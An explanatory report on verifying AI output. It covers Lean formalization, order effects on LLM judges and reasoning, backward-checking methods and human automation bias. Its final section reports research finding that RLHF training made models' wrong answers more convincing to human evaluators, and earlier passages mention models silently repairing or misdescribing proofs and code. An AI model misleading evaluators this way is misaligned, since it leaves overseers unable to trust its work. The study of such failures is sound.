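| "Free delivery on orders above £50" | Same as the old one | The programs agree, but someone who knows the rule may spot "above" |
| "Free delivery on orders of £50 or more" | Follows the intended rule | The programs disagree about an order of exactly £50 |
| "Free delivery on large orders" | Unpredictable | Very little, because the description is too vague |

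In the second row, the model has described what the code was probably meant to do. That would be a bad mistake in a description someone planned to rely on, but in a round trip it exposes the bug, as long as the programmer runs both programs on an order of exactly £50. Both would give the same results for orders of £20 and £80.

In their code experiment, Mahbub and Feng discarded the 2% of rewritten programs whose output differed from the original's, because they needed the rewrites to keep the original errors. Someone looking for bugs would start with those programs, since in each one the rewriting either introduced an error or fixed one.

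### Writing a proof so that a computer can check it

The largest change of form comes with Lean, the proof-checking language that some of the mathematical systems described earlier use. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes formalizing a proof as rewriting it into code that Lean can verify. Freer and Subramanian's *Lean* (2026) explains that a small trusted part of the software, the kernel, checks every finished proof. Nobody has to trust whoever wrote the proof, which makes Lean well suited to proofs by AI.

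Most rewordings are useful only if they preserve the error. But a complete Lean proof can't preserve an error of reasoning, because the kernel rejects any step that doesn't follow. Whoever formalizes a faulty argument will therefore get stuck, repair the argument or end up proving something else. Getting stuck exposes the error. If an AI system repairs the argument without saying so, the theorem is true, but the written proof is still wrong and may mislead people who read it to learn the method.

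On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, reporting progress on 372 mathematical problems. *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (Retraction Watch, 2026) reports that a single sign error led to all three withdrawals. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. Someone reading prose can easily carry a wrong plus or minus sign from one line to the next, but if the proof were translated into Lean, the first line that depended on the wrong sign would fail.

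About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about formal mathematics. None of the three withdrawn manuscripts did. This is encouraging but weak evidence by itself, because the three shared one error and so amount to a single case, and a manuscript chosen at random had about a 55% chance of having no Lean code. The better reason to trust the formalized results is how Lean works. OpenAI also distinguished formalized from unformalized results in its release notes, warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues" (quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection*, 2026).

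*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) gives a slightly lower share of results with a complete Lean proof, 42%. It also counts 14 other papers that needed repairs, which it describes as normal for research at this level.

Mathematicians have begun to check their own papers in this way. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) describes taking a course on Lean in 2025 and probably being its worst student. In early 2026, Taylor and a colleague used AI to translate two of their joint papers into Lean within a month. Taylor reckons that about ten hours of classes were enough to check that the formal versions were correct.

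Taylor also uses Lean while a paper is still in progress. A paper of more than 100 pages on differential equations may have five or six largely separate parts that have to fit together at the end. Verifying each part as it is finished gives the authors a "checkpoint", so they can take more risks with the next one.

But an author who lets AI write the Lean code is not really rereading the proof. Taylor uses AI-written code to check quickly that a theorem is correct. He thinks that people who formalize a proof by hand, to the standard of Lean's main library, gain perhaps the deepest understanding of it, because they have to find the best way to state the theorem and the most efficient way to prove it. Formalizing by hand is much closer to what Shklovsky meant by making perception slow and difficult, and it takes far more work.

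### A correct proof of the wrong statement

Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement. It can't check that the formal statement means what the author had in mind. The sentence about risk shows the problem on a small scale. Suppose someone defines the relative increase as

(new risk − old risk) / old risk

If the risk rises from 2% to 3%, dividing the increase by the old risk gives 1/2, and nobody can prove in Lean that the risk rose by a third. But if the person formalizing the claim repeats the author's mistake and divides by the new risk, the result is 1/3, and Lean will accept a proof that the risk rose by a third. The proof is valid, but readers will take it to mean that the risk rose by a third of its old value, which is false.

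Xena gives an example from real mathematics. Fermat's Last Theorem concerns positive whole numbers. A careless formal version might say that for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, with *n* at least 3,

*a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ ≠ *c*ⁿ

This statement is false, although it looks right. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean will accept it as a statement because it is grammatical, but will reject any attempted proof.

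When a formal statement is too easy, its proof can succeed, so the author doesn't get the warning that a failed proof would give. If someone formalized Fermat's Last Theorem only for *n* = 4, Lean would accept a proof of that case, which Fermat himself settled. A faulty definition can be worse. If it requires a number to be both odd and even, no such number exists, and Lean will accept any claim about such numbers.

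About 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code have a simpler mismatch, in that the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper's stated main result is Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but the main result in its Lean code is one of the paper's corollaries, so the code doesn't confirm the conjecture. OpenAI had not claimed that it does, and Xena suspects that the company published before some of the formal versions were complete. A reader who saw only that the paper comes with Lean code could easily misunderstand what the computer had checked.

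Comparing the statements can be a lot of work. A Lean expert can spot the problem with zero in two lines of code, but many advanced concepts are not yet in Lean's main library, which human experts check carefully. Just stating the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, in Lean takes more than 10,000 lines of code beyond that library. The formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetry groups, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions.

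In that case, Xena considers the existence of a proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. If one of the groups on the list had a faulty definition, the real group would probably be missing, the classification would be false, and the proof would have failed. This reasoning works for theorems stating that a list is complete, but it gives much less protection when a mistake would make the theorem easier to prove.

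Back-translation could help. Someone who had not seen the paper could put the formal statement into ordinary language, and the author could compare the result with the paper's theorem. The translator would need to work from the definitions and ignore suggestive names. A model given code labelled "FermatsLastTheorem" may describe the famous theorem instead of the code, and so correct the mistake about zero without reporting it. Trying a few small numbers in the statement, starting with 0, would catch that mistake regardless of who translated it.

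## Does checking in another order, or from the end to the start, help models?

Rearranging a text can reveal that a model's judgement is unreliable, but there is little evidence that it helps the model find errors. Reasoning from an answer back to the question catches some wrong answers, but in experiments from 2022 and 2023 it added little beyond solving the problem several times and taking the most common answer.

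Checking "backward" can mean several things. A user can rearrange the parts of a text, such as the steps of a proof, and give a model the new version, or leave the text as it is and ask the model to assume the answer is correct and work out something the question stated. A developer can also train a separate model to predict earlier words from later ones and use it to score answers.

### Asking a judge twice

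When a model compares two answers, its choice may depend on which one comes first. Researchers therefore often have the model judge each pair in both orders, as Mahbub and Feng did, and keep only the consistent verdicts.

In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four models each judged 1,200 pairs in both orders and had to pick a winner. Swapping the order changed the winner in 24% of pairs for GPT-OSS-120B, the lowest rate, and 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1, the highest, compared with the 50% expected from picking at random.

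The direction of the bias also varies. In *BayesJudge* (2026), the order seemed to affect Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict in 908 comparisons, and the model chose the second answer in 794 of them. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had only 142 such comparisons and a much weaker preference for the second answer. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tried the two-way procedure on 1,120 pairs with three smaller models before adopting it. The models' verdicts were inconsistent in 25.3% to 76.2% of cases.

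Order can matter even when a judge scores answers against a rubric instead of comparing them directly. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), changing only the order within the rubric led to a different top-ranked answer for 15% to 41% of prompts.

How much a swap reveals depends on why the judge is wrong. Suppose a judge can tell which answer is better in 60 of 100 pairs. The table shows the results of different ways it might treat the other 40.

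| What the judge does in the other 40 pairs | Verdicts that change after the swap | Consistent verdicts | Wrong verdicts among the consistent ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the first answer | 40 | 60 | 0 |
| Guesses at random each time | About 20 | About 80 | About 10 |
| Prefers the worse answer because of a mistaken belief | 0 | 100 | 40 |

Swapping the order fully corrects for a pure position bias but does nothing about a mistaken belief. Mahbub and Feng still found self-preference after swapping the order.

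### The order of premises

The order of premises also affects how well models reason. In *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Chen, Chi and colleagues (2024) gave four models facts and "if X, then Y" rules about made-up words, and asked them to prove a conclusion. Each version of a problem had the same rules in a different order. The table shows how often two of the models gave a completely valid proof when the proof required 12 rules.

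| Order of the rules | GPT-4-turbo | PaLM 2-L |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in the proof | 96.5% | 88.0% |
| Unrelated to the proof | 82.0% | 65.5% |
| Exact reverse of the proof | 84.0% | 57.5% |

The models tended to use the rules in the order they appeared. If the next rule didn't apply yet, they sometimes invented a fact so that it would. GPT-4-turbo did this in 1.5% of problems when the rules were in the order of the proof and in 12.5% when they were reversed.

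Chen and colleagues found a similar effect in school maths. In one of their problems, Thomas withdraws $1,000 in $20 bills, uses half of the remaining bills to pay for something, triples his money and changes it all into $5 bills. The fact that he lost 10 bills on the way home, before he paid for anything, appears only after these steps. He should end up with 240 bills. GPT-4-turbo subtracted the lost bills at the end and got 290, although it had solved the version in which the loss appeared earlier in the text.

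Across 220 such problems, GPT-4-turbo's accuracy fell from 94.1% to 85.0% after reordering. An ordinary rearrangement would probably have a smaller effect, because the researchers used a program to search for orders that made a model fail, and kept those that didn't change the correct answer.

These models are now old, and newer ones that reason at length seem less sensitive to order, though it still affects them. In *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems*, Es-sebbani, Marquer and colleagues (2026) tested four open reasoning models on lists of conditions such as "either Ann is on the Blue team or Bob is on the Red team". The models had to decide whether all the conditions could hold at once. Shuffling the conditions significantly changed accuracy in all four families of problems the researchers compared.

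In one family, shuffling made the models more accurate. Es-sebbani and colleagues think that related conditions had formed misleading patterns when they were next to each other, which led the models to settle too early on a wrong interpretation of the problem's structure. Defamiliarization is supposed to help in this way, but the researchers did not separately test this explanation, and nobody facing a new problem would know in advance whether shuffling would help or hurt. Moving a single important condition made no significant difference, perhaps because the models often began by restating the problem as an unordered set.

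In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Jiang and Zhai (2026) described lines of up to 1,024 people with sentences such as "Amy is in front of Bob", then asked models whether one person was in front of another. Reshuffling the sentences changed the accuracy of GPT models by at most 1.4 points. However, the sentences were already in random order, so this doesn't show how much a logical order would have helped. Rewriting every sentence the other way round, as in "Bob is behind Amy", lowered the accuracy of GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 by a further 9.1 and 11.2 points.

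More reasoning almost removed these failures. GPT-5.4 answered 77.1% of the original questions correctly without reasoning and 99.9% with high reasoning effort. With high effort, it also got 99.4% right when the sentences were both reshuffled and partly rewritten. But in a separate test with 2,048 people, it scored 94.0% on the original version and only 65.0% on the altered one. Jiang and Zhai used a different rewriting method for that test, so the length may not be the only cause of the gap.

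English-language tests may also understate the problem. *Lost in Reordering* (2026) rearranged groups of words in school maths questions in Hindi, which allows fairly free word order. Accuracy fell by 31 points for Llama-3.1-8B, by about 10 for GPT-OSS-20B and by about 4 for Qwen3-30B.

Developers can try to remove this sensitivity to order through training. In *Order Doesn't Matter, But Reasoning Does* (2025), training Llama-3-8B on solutions with shuffled steps raised its score on one set of logic problems by 3.55 points in the usual order and 3.90 in a shuffled order. But another model in the same test got slightly worse.

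### Proofreading from the last step to the first

No published experiment seems to have tested whether models find more errors when they check a text's sentences, or a proof's steps, in reverse order. University writing centres recommend proofreading backwards to students, also without much direct evidence. The results on premises suggest that reversing the order could easily make a model worse at following an argument.

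The way models process text is another reason to be cautious about reversing it. In most language models, the internal representation of each token can draw on earlier tokens but not later ones. When a model reads a proof in the usual order, it already has the premises when it reaches the conclusion. When it reads the proof in reverse, it reaches the conclusion first and can relate the two only while it processes the premises or writes its reply. This might reduce the influence of a persuasive build-up, but it would also make a valid inference harder to follow.

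Telling a model to "read from the end" doesn't change its input, so the user would have to reverse the text. Numbering the steps before reversing them would keep references such as "by step 2" intact.

Reversing the order of a long document's sections also does little to help a model check the middle. Earlier research cited in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* found that models make better use of information near the beginning or end of their input. Reversal swaps the beginning and the end but leaves the middle where it was. Moving the middle sections to the front would help more.

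One small hint in favour of reversal comes from a puzzle in *Parameterized Argumentation-based Reasoning Tasks for Benchmarking Generative Language Models* (2025), with statements by Alice, Bob, Charlie and Dan. GPT-4o worked through them from top to bottom and got the answer wrong, but got it right when Dan's statement came first and Alice's last. Over all the shuffled puzzles, GPT-4o's score on a combined measure of accuracy rose by 8.14 points, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell by 16.48. GPT-4o's detection rate rose but its precision fell, so shuffling did not simply improve its performance.

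A model can also get the right answer from an argument without following it. In *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026), models were given reasoning with its lines in random order and had to extract the answer. Shuffling the lines didn't change the accuracy of GPT-OSS-120B or DeepSeek-V3.1 on a set of difficult science questions. Even with all the words in random order, DeepSeek-V3.1 got 89.67% on competition maths problems, and all three models tested did much better than they did without the reasoning. An experiment on reverse proofreading would therefore have to ask models to find the faulty step, since a correct final answer wouldn't show that they had checked the steps.

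In a simple experiment, researchers could plant local and relational errors in a set of documents and have a model review each document twice, either in the same order both times or once in each direction. If direction affects which errors the model notices, one review in each direction should find more errors than two in the same order. The researchers would also need to count false alarms.

### Hiding a number in the question

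Backward reasoning leaves the order of the text alone. Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Better Reasoners with Self-Verification*, developed a version for maths problems. Suppose the question is: "A teacher has three boxes of 12 pencils and gives away 8 pencils. How many are left?" The method works as follows:

1. The model solves the problem several times, which may produce different answers, such as 28 and 30.
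2. A program hides one number in the question, for example by replacing 12 with *x*.
3. The model assumes that one of the answers is correct and solves for *x*.
4. The program compares the result with the number it hid.
5. After repeating this for the other numbers and answers, the program chooses the answer that most often led back to the original numbers.

With the correct answer, 28, the model recovers the hidden number:

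3*x* − 8 = 28, so *x* = 12

With the wrong answer, 30, it does not:

3*x* − 8 = 30, so *x* ≈ 12.67

This is a good way to catch a slip in calculation, because the backward problem needs different arithmetic. A model that got 30 by multiplying 3 by 12 incorrectly now has to add and divide, and is unlikely to make a second slip that cancels the first.

The check is much weaker if the model has misunderstood the question. Suppose it reads "gives away" as "receives". It then calculates 3 × 12 + 8 = 44. If it misreads the question in the same way when working backward, it gets

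3*x* + 8 = 44, so *x* = 12

The wrong answer passes the check, and the correct one would fail because 3*x* + 8 = 28 gives *x* ≈ 6.67. The misreading counts as a shared error even though the same model is both author and checker.

A model doesn't always repeat its misreading when it works backward from an answer. *Forward-Backward Reasoning in Large Language Models for Mathematical Verification* (Jiang, Shi and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the sum of three consecutive odd numbers is 69 and the question asks for the smallest. A model answered 23 in 24 of 40 attempts, apparently giving the middle number instead of the smallest. In the other 16, it gave the correct answer, 21 (21 + 23 + 25 = 69). The researchers then hid the 69 and had the model work out the sum from each answer. It recovered 69 in all ten attempts when the smallest number was assumed to be 21, but got 75 every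 time when it was assumed to be 23.

Their method, FOBAR, combines the two kinds of evidence:

Score ∝ √(share of forward votes × share of backward successes)

The score for 21 is √(16/40 × 1), or about 0.63. The score for 23 is almost zero, although it won the original vote. But the difference is rarely this clear. On average, correct answers led to the hidden number only about twice as often as wrong ones did, which means that many wrong answers passed individual checks.

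The hidden number also has to affect the answer. Weng and colleagues describe a question about how much someone earned at the weekend if she worked 9 hours on Friday, 10 on Saturday and 3 on Sunday. Nobody can recover the 9 from the answer, because Friday's hours don't affect it, so the method hides each number in turn. Even a relevant number can't always be recovered. If someone with 50 pencils can fill four boxes of 12, the answer "four" is consistent with any number from 48 to 59.

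### How much backward checking helped

Weng and colleagues report that their method raised an early OpenAI model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 60.8% to 65.1%. But this compares one attempt at each problem with five attempts followed by repeated checks. A fairer comparison is with majority voting, in which the model also solves each problem several times and the most common answer is used.

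| Model | Problems | Majority vote | Vote plus backward check |
|---|---|---|---|
| code-davinci-002 (Weng and colleagues) | GSM8K | 78.00% | 78.32% |
| text-davinci-003 (FOBAR) | Average of six sets | 81.4% | 83.5% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo (FOBAR) | Average of six sets | 85.5% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 (FOBAR) | Average of six sets | 91.1% | 91.4% |

The gains from FOBAR shrank as the models improved, even as a share of the errors that remained. The check eliminated about 11% of text-davinci-003's remaining errors, 8% of GPT-3.5-Turbo's and 3% of GPT-4's. The last figure is especially uncertain because the researchers ran each experiment only once. Still, the pattern fits the idea that a stronger model's remaining mistakes are harder for it to correct.

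A check that chooses between answers also can't help if all of them are wrong. In one set of results for GPT-3.5-Turbo, majority voting failed on 505 problems, and on 211 of these the model never produced the right answer. FOBAR reduced the other 294 failures to 240.

FOBAR took considerable extra computing because it made eight backward attempts for each combination of hidden number and candidate answer. A question with three numbers and two candidates needed 48 backward attempts, on top of the ten forward ones for GPT-4. The majority vote in the table didn't use that extra computing, although Jiang and colleagues found that more votes helped little.

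### Rebuilding the question from the solution

A different kind of backward check is better suited to catching misreadings. In *RCoT* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a model reads only a solution and tries to reconstruct the question. It then splits the original and reconstructed questions into lists of conditions and compares the lists. If someone solved the pencil problem by adding 8, the teacher in the reconstructed question would probably receive 8 pencils, and the comparison would expose the mistake. But if the solution contained the error 3 × 12 = 38, the reconstructed question would match the original and the check would miss the error.

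The results fit this division closely. The researchers examined 100 wrong solutions by ChatGPT. In 45 of them, the model had overlooked or invented a condition or misunderstood the question, and RCoT found the cause in 26 of those. The other 55 contained calculation, logic or other errors, and RCoT found none of them. Because every solution was wrong, the test couldn't measure how often RCoT reports errors in correct solutions.

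RCoT raised ChatGPT's accuracy on GSM8K from 79.0% to 82.0%. The gain depended on comparing the original and reconstructed questions condition by condition. When the model compared them as a whole, accuracy fell to 74.2%, lower than with no check. One original question asked how many groups of three someone could make from 9 eggs, and also mentioned 99 bananas and 27 marbles. The reconstructed question asked about grouping all the items. The model described the two as essentially the same when it compared them as a whole, and detected the difference only when it compared their conditions one by one.

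Xue and colleagues also measured token use across seven sets of problems. One run of RCoT used about 1,800 tokens per problem and averaged 79.4% accuracy. A majority vote over 30 solutions used about 5,600 tokens and averaged 83.5%. Three runs of RCoT combined by voting used about as many tokens as the majority vote and reached 84.5%, one point higher.

The proof-writing system QED makes a similar comparison when it checks a proof against the original problem, so the idea is still used with much stronger models.

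### Models trained to run in reverse

An ordinary language model estimates how probable an answer is, given the question. A reverse model learns from text in reverse order, so it predicts each token from the ones that come after it. Given an answer, it can estimate how probable the question is. Bayes' rule shows why that might be useful:

P(question | answer) = P(answer | question) × P(question) / P(answer)

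When a model ranks several answers to one question, P(question) is the same for all of them, so an answer's reverse score depends on how many times as probable the answer is with the question as without it. Suppose the vague answer "It depends on several factors" has a probability of 2% after a particular question and 1% in general, while a specific answer has a probability of 1% after the question and 0.01% in general. The ordinary score is twice as high for the vague answer, but the reverse score is 50 times as high for the specific one, because the question makes the specific answer 100 times as probable and the vague answer only twice as probable.

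A perfect forward model would already contain all this information, but actual models trained in opposite directions make different estimates, so one may correct some of the other's mistakes. A specific answer can still be wrong, though, and "There are 30 pencils left" points to the pencil question about as strongly as "There are 28 pencils left" does. A reverse model has a better chance of telling them apart if the answer includes its working, since it can then assess whether the question fits the calculation.

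*Time-Reversal Provides Unsupervised Feedback to LLMs* (2024) introduces models that score text in the reverse direction and reports that they gave useful feedback on ordinary models' answers in several applications. Scoring an answer this way is also much faster than having a model critique it, because the reverse model only scores existing text, while a critique has to be written token by token.

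*LEDOM* (2025) describes reverse models with 2 billion and 7 billion parameters. Using them to rerank ordinary models' solutions improved results on two mathematics competitions. The largest gains were 6.6% on AIME 2024 and 15% on AMC 2023. AIME 2024 had only 30 problems, so if the 6.6% is in percentage points, it amounts to two more problems solved.

The main expense is training the reverse model beforehand. The LEDOM models were trained on 435 billion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, training the larger one took about 1.8 × 10²² operations. That is small by current standards, but a developer who wanted a reverse model as capable as its best ordinary one might have to pay for a second training run about as large as the ordinary model's.

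Adapting an existing model may take less training. In *Reverse Modeling in Large Language Models* (2024), a model trained on normal text was initially poor at predicting reversed text but improved rapidly after a few training steps. It remained better at normal text throughout. Its poor initial performance suggests that an ordinary chatbot would struggle with a page that a user had reversed word by word, since it would have had little training on such text.

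Reverse scores, like majority votes, can only pick the best of the available answers. They also apply to an answer as a whole. Someone correcting a draft would need to locate its errors, but neither reverse-model project tested whether such a score could locate a planted error.

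## Do these changes help people who check AI output?

Asking people to give their own answer before they see an AI's can make them less likely to accept bad advice, but it hasn't reliably made their final answers more accurate. Programmers find some bugs more often when the file containing them comes first in a code review. Highlighting uncertain words has had disappointing results. There is little direct evidence on whether plainer wording would stop people from accepting persuasive wrong answers.

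### Why people accept wrong answers from AI

Someone checking AI output didn't write it, so they can't fill in words from memory as an author might. But they often asked for the work, know roughly what it should contain and expect it to be right. The text is usually fluent, so it shows few surface signs of carelessness.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half the physicians received recommendations that contained deliberate errors for three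 of the cases.

Physicians scored 84.9% on average with error-free AI recommendations and 73.3% with flawed ones. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors affected only the three altered cases, scores on those cases were about 28 points lower on average. No group worked without AI, so part of the gap may come from not receiving good advice rather than from being misled.

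Other studies measure how often bad advice overturns a correct judgement. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated whether a measurement was above or below 25%, then saw an AI's estimate. In 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of the threshold 67 times, which corrected 29 mistakes and introduced 38. The paper puts the rate of automation bias at about 7% (38 of 560). The rate must be higher among assessments where the expert was initially right and the AI was wrong, because the 560 also include all the other assessments.

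Effort matters too. The *International AI Safety Report* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work.

People can also trust AI too little. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* summarizes a study of 227 radiologists in which an AI model alone outperformed 78% of them, yet its help did not improve their average accuracy. The radiologists gave its output too little weight, which the researchers called automation neglect. A change that only makes people more suspicious would worsen this problem.

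### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts people before they quickly accept an answer and makes them think. One version makes them commit to their own answer before they see the AI's. Sequential unmasking similarly makes a forensic examiner record an analysis before seeing the suspect's print.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three ways of delaying an AI's suggestions in an online experiment with 199 people. Participants looked at photographs of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to reduce the carbohydrates most. The simulated AI explained its suggestions, but it overlooked the main source of carbohydrates in a quarter of the questions. Some participants saw its suggestion immediately, while others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button to see it.

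The table shows how often participants identified the right ingredient. The last row can be calculated from the other two.

| Questions | No AI | AI suggestion shown immediately | AI suggestion with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| All | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| AI right | About 40% | About 72% | About 67% |

When the AI was wrong, forcing recovered a little under half of the accuracy that people lost by seeing its suggestion. But it made no significant difference overall, apparently because people also rejected more of the good suggestions. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the results don't show that answering first works better than a 30-second wait.

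A more recent trial with doctors compared the two orders directly. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, had 70 US clinicians diagnose up to six written cases with a customized version of GPT-4. Those who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%. Those who answered first scored 75%, then 82% after revising their answers with the AI. The final three-point difference between the two orders was not significant (95% confidence interval from 1.7 points in favour of answering first to 7.6 in favour of seeing the AI first). But the clinicians who saw the AI's analysis first did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps, by 8.9 points.

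The AI alone averaged 87%, so clinicians had more to gain than to lose from its advice. Because the researchers planted no errors, the trial can't show how well answering first protects people from bad advice.

The procedure also made the AI less independent. Clinicians who answered first pasted their answers into the conversation along with the case. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's own list included all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time in this group, compared with 3% when the AI went first. Everett and colleagues concluded that the clinicians' answers had influenced the model, despite instructions to disregard them. Someone who wants two independent opinions can write their own answer where the model can't see it.

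People who answer first can also be misled by advice that looks well supported. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions, then saw an AI's answer with its sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones.

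In 48 cases, the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of the AI's sources supported its answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. The researchers did not assign the sources at random, so some of the AI's wrong answers may have been harder to reject for other reasons. Removing citations would not be a good solution, because the AI was right 92.9% of the time when most of the physicians rating a question saw support for its answer, and 65.8% when they didn't. Every physician answered before seeing the AI's answer, so the study doesn't show whether answering first helped.

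*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people in which three forcing methods did not reduce bias from AI recommendations about the risk of psychiatric patients becoming violent.

### Checking AI drafts and plans

Comparing an AI's answer with one's own is easier for a multiple-choice question than for a page of text. In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024), Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues had 34 people use a reference document to edit AI-written replies to questions about company policies. Depending on the condition, people saw highlighted text, read the document first or wrote their own reply first. These steps improved the replies overall but did not significantly reduce the damage from statements the AI had made up.

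People often added the AI's text to their own correct reply, even when the two conflicted. Someone who disagrees with the AI on a multiple-choice question has to pick one answer, but in a document they can keep both and leave in a contradiction that should have prompted a check.

Asking people a specific question about the work may help more. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people received writing tasks, each with an AI's plan and draft. Before judging whether the draft was ready, some identified assumptions behind the plan, some considered what would happen if a step changed, some did both and some did neither. Asking about assumptions reduced overreliance the most and did not increase mental effort. Asking both questions worked no better than asking about assumptions alone, and may have worked worse.

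### The order of files in a code review

Code review tools usually list the changed files alphabetically, so a file's name can determine when a reviewer reaches it. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) asked 106 people, mostly software developers, to review a change with five files. The first and last files each contained a bug, and the researchers swapped those two files for about half the reviewers.

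| Bug | Found when first | Found when last |
|---|---|---|
| A condition that left out one customer level | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| A missing "break" command | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

Only the first row shows a statistically significant difference. Fregnan and colleagues report 64% lower odds of finding the bug when it was in the last file, which is easy to misread as a 64% lower probability. The probability fell by about 41%, from 61% to 36%. The smaller difference in the second row could be due to chance, but the experiment doesn't show that position has no effect on that kind of bug.

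Reviewers had the first file on screen for 8.6 minutes on average and the last for 6.1, so they may have tired or hurried towards the end. Most of them thought a file's position had not affected whether they found the bugs.

Reversing the file order for a single reviewer would only cause other files to be neglected, but two reviewers could start from opposite ends. Suppose each has a 61% chance of finding a bug in the first file they read and a 36% chance in the last, and they work independently. If both use the same order, at least one of them will find a bug in the first file about 85% of the time and in the last file 59% of the time. If they use opposite orders, the chance is about 75% for both files. The average rises only from 72% to 75%, but the last file no longer gets a much weaker check.

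Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Does Order Matter?*, looked for a similar effect in 330,343 code changes from 182 projects. Of the files listed first, 56.7% were later involved in a bug fix, compared with 61.5% of the files listed 30th. This is weak evidence that a file's position makes people miss bugs, because only changes with at least 30 files have a 30th file, and very large changes had more bugs anyway. Alphabetical order may also put different kinds of files in different positions.

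Neither study specifically tested how people review AI-written code. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) found that programs by three language models were generally simpler and more repetitive than human code but contained more high-risk security vulnerabilities. Reviewers probably tire in much the same way whether a person or an AI wrote the code, but the size of the effect could differ.

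### Highlighting uncertain passages

Highlighting changes how a text looks and also adds information about where to look. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with AI answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw the answers alone, and the others also saw one of three displays: a single uncertainty score for the answer, a score for each argument in a diagram, or red shading on uncertain words.

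The shading made people agree with the AI more. The diagram didn't increase agreement, but people who saw it were less likely to search the web or follow the links provided. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy, although this may be partly because the questions were so hard.

One possible reason is how the researchers calculated the shading. They defined a word's uncertainty as 1 minus the probability the model gave it, so a word with a probability of 90% had an uncertainty of 10%. If the model splits its probability between "begins" and "starts", the word it produces will be shaded although no fact is in doubt, while a wrong dose with a high probability will stay unshaded. Readers may then take the lack of shading to mean the dose is right. The three displays also differed in how they looked and how the researchers calculated the scores, so the experiment can't isolate the effect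 of finer detail.

Highlights seem more useful when they help people compare an answer with its evidence. In *HoT* (2025), 63 students checked AI answers to maths and reading questions faster when the facts the answers relied on were highlighted. Similarly, *AI Watchdog* cites five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking them took less effort than solving the problem.

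### Training on human approval

Developers often train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the first model learns to produce answers that score well. If raters can't spot a subtle mistake, this training could reward answers that merely look right.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with two small, older models. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer about a long story, and ten programming students had ten minutes to judge each program. RLHF barely improved the models' accuracy, but it made their wrong answers more convincing. The table shows how often evaluators accepted wrong answers.

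| Task | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, with a scoring model trained for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, with a general scoring model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the story model's invented evidence was more believable and its arguments were less often self-contradictory. The programs became harder to read but often passed the simple tests that evaluators wrote. Evaluators spent slightly longer on these programs than on the earlier ones, so they had not become lazier.

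In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious problems with the training. The software had cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The scoring model was not given the story, so it could reward a plausible argument but could not check it. When Chandna and colleagues corrected these problems in one of the three set-ups and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

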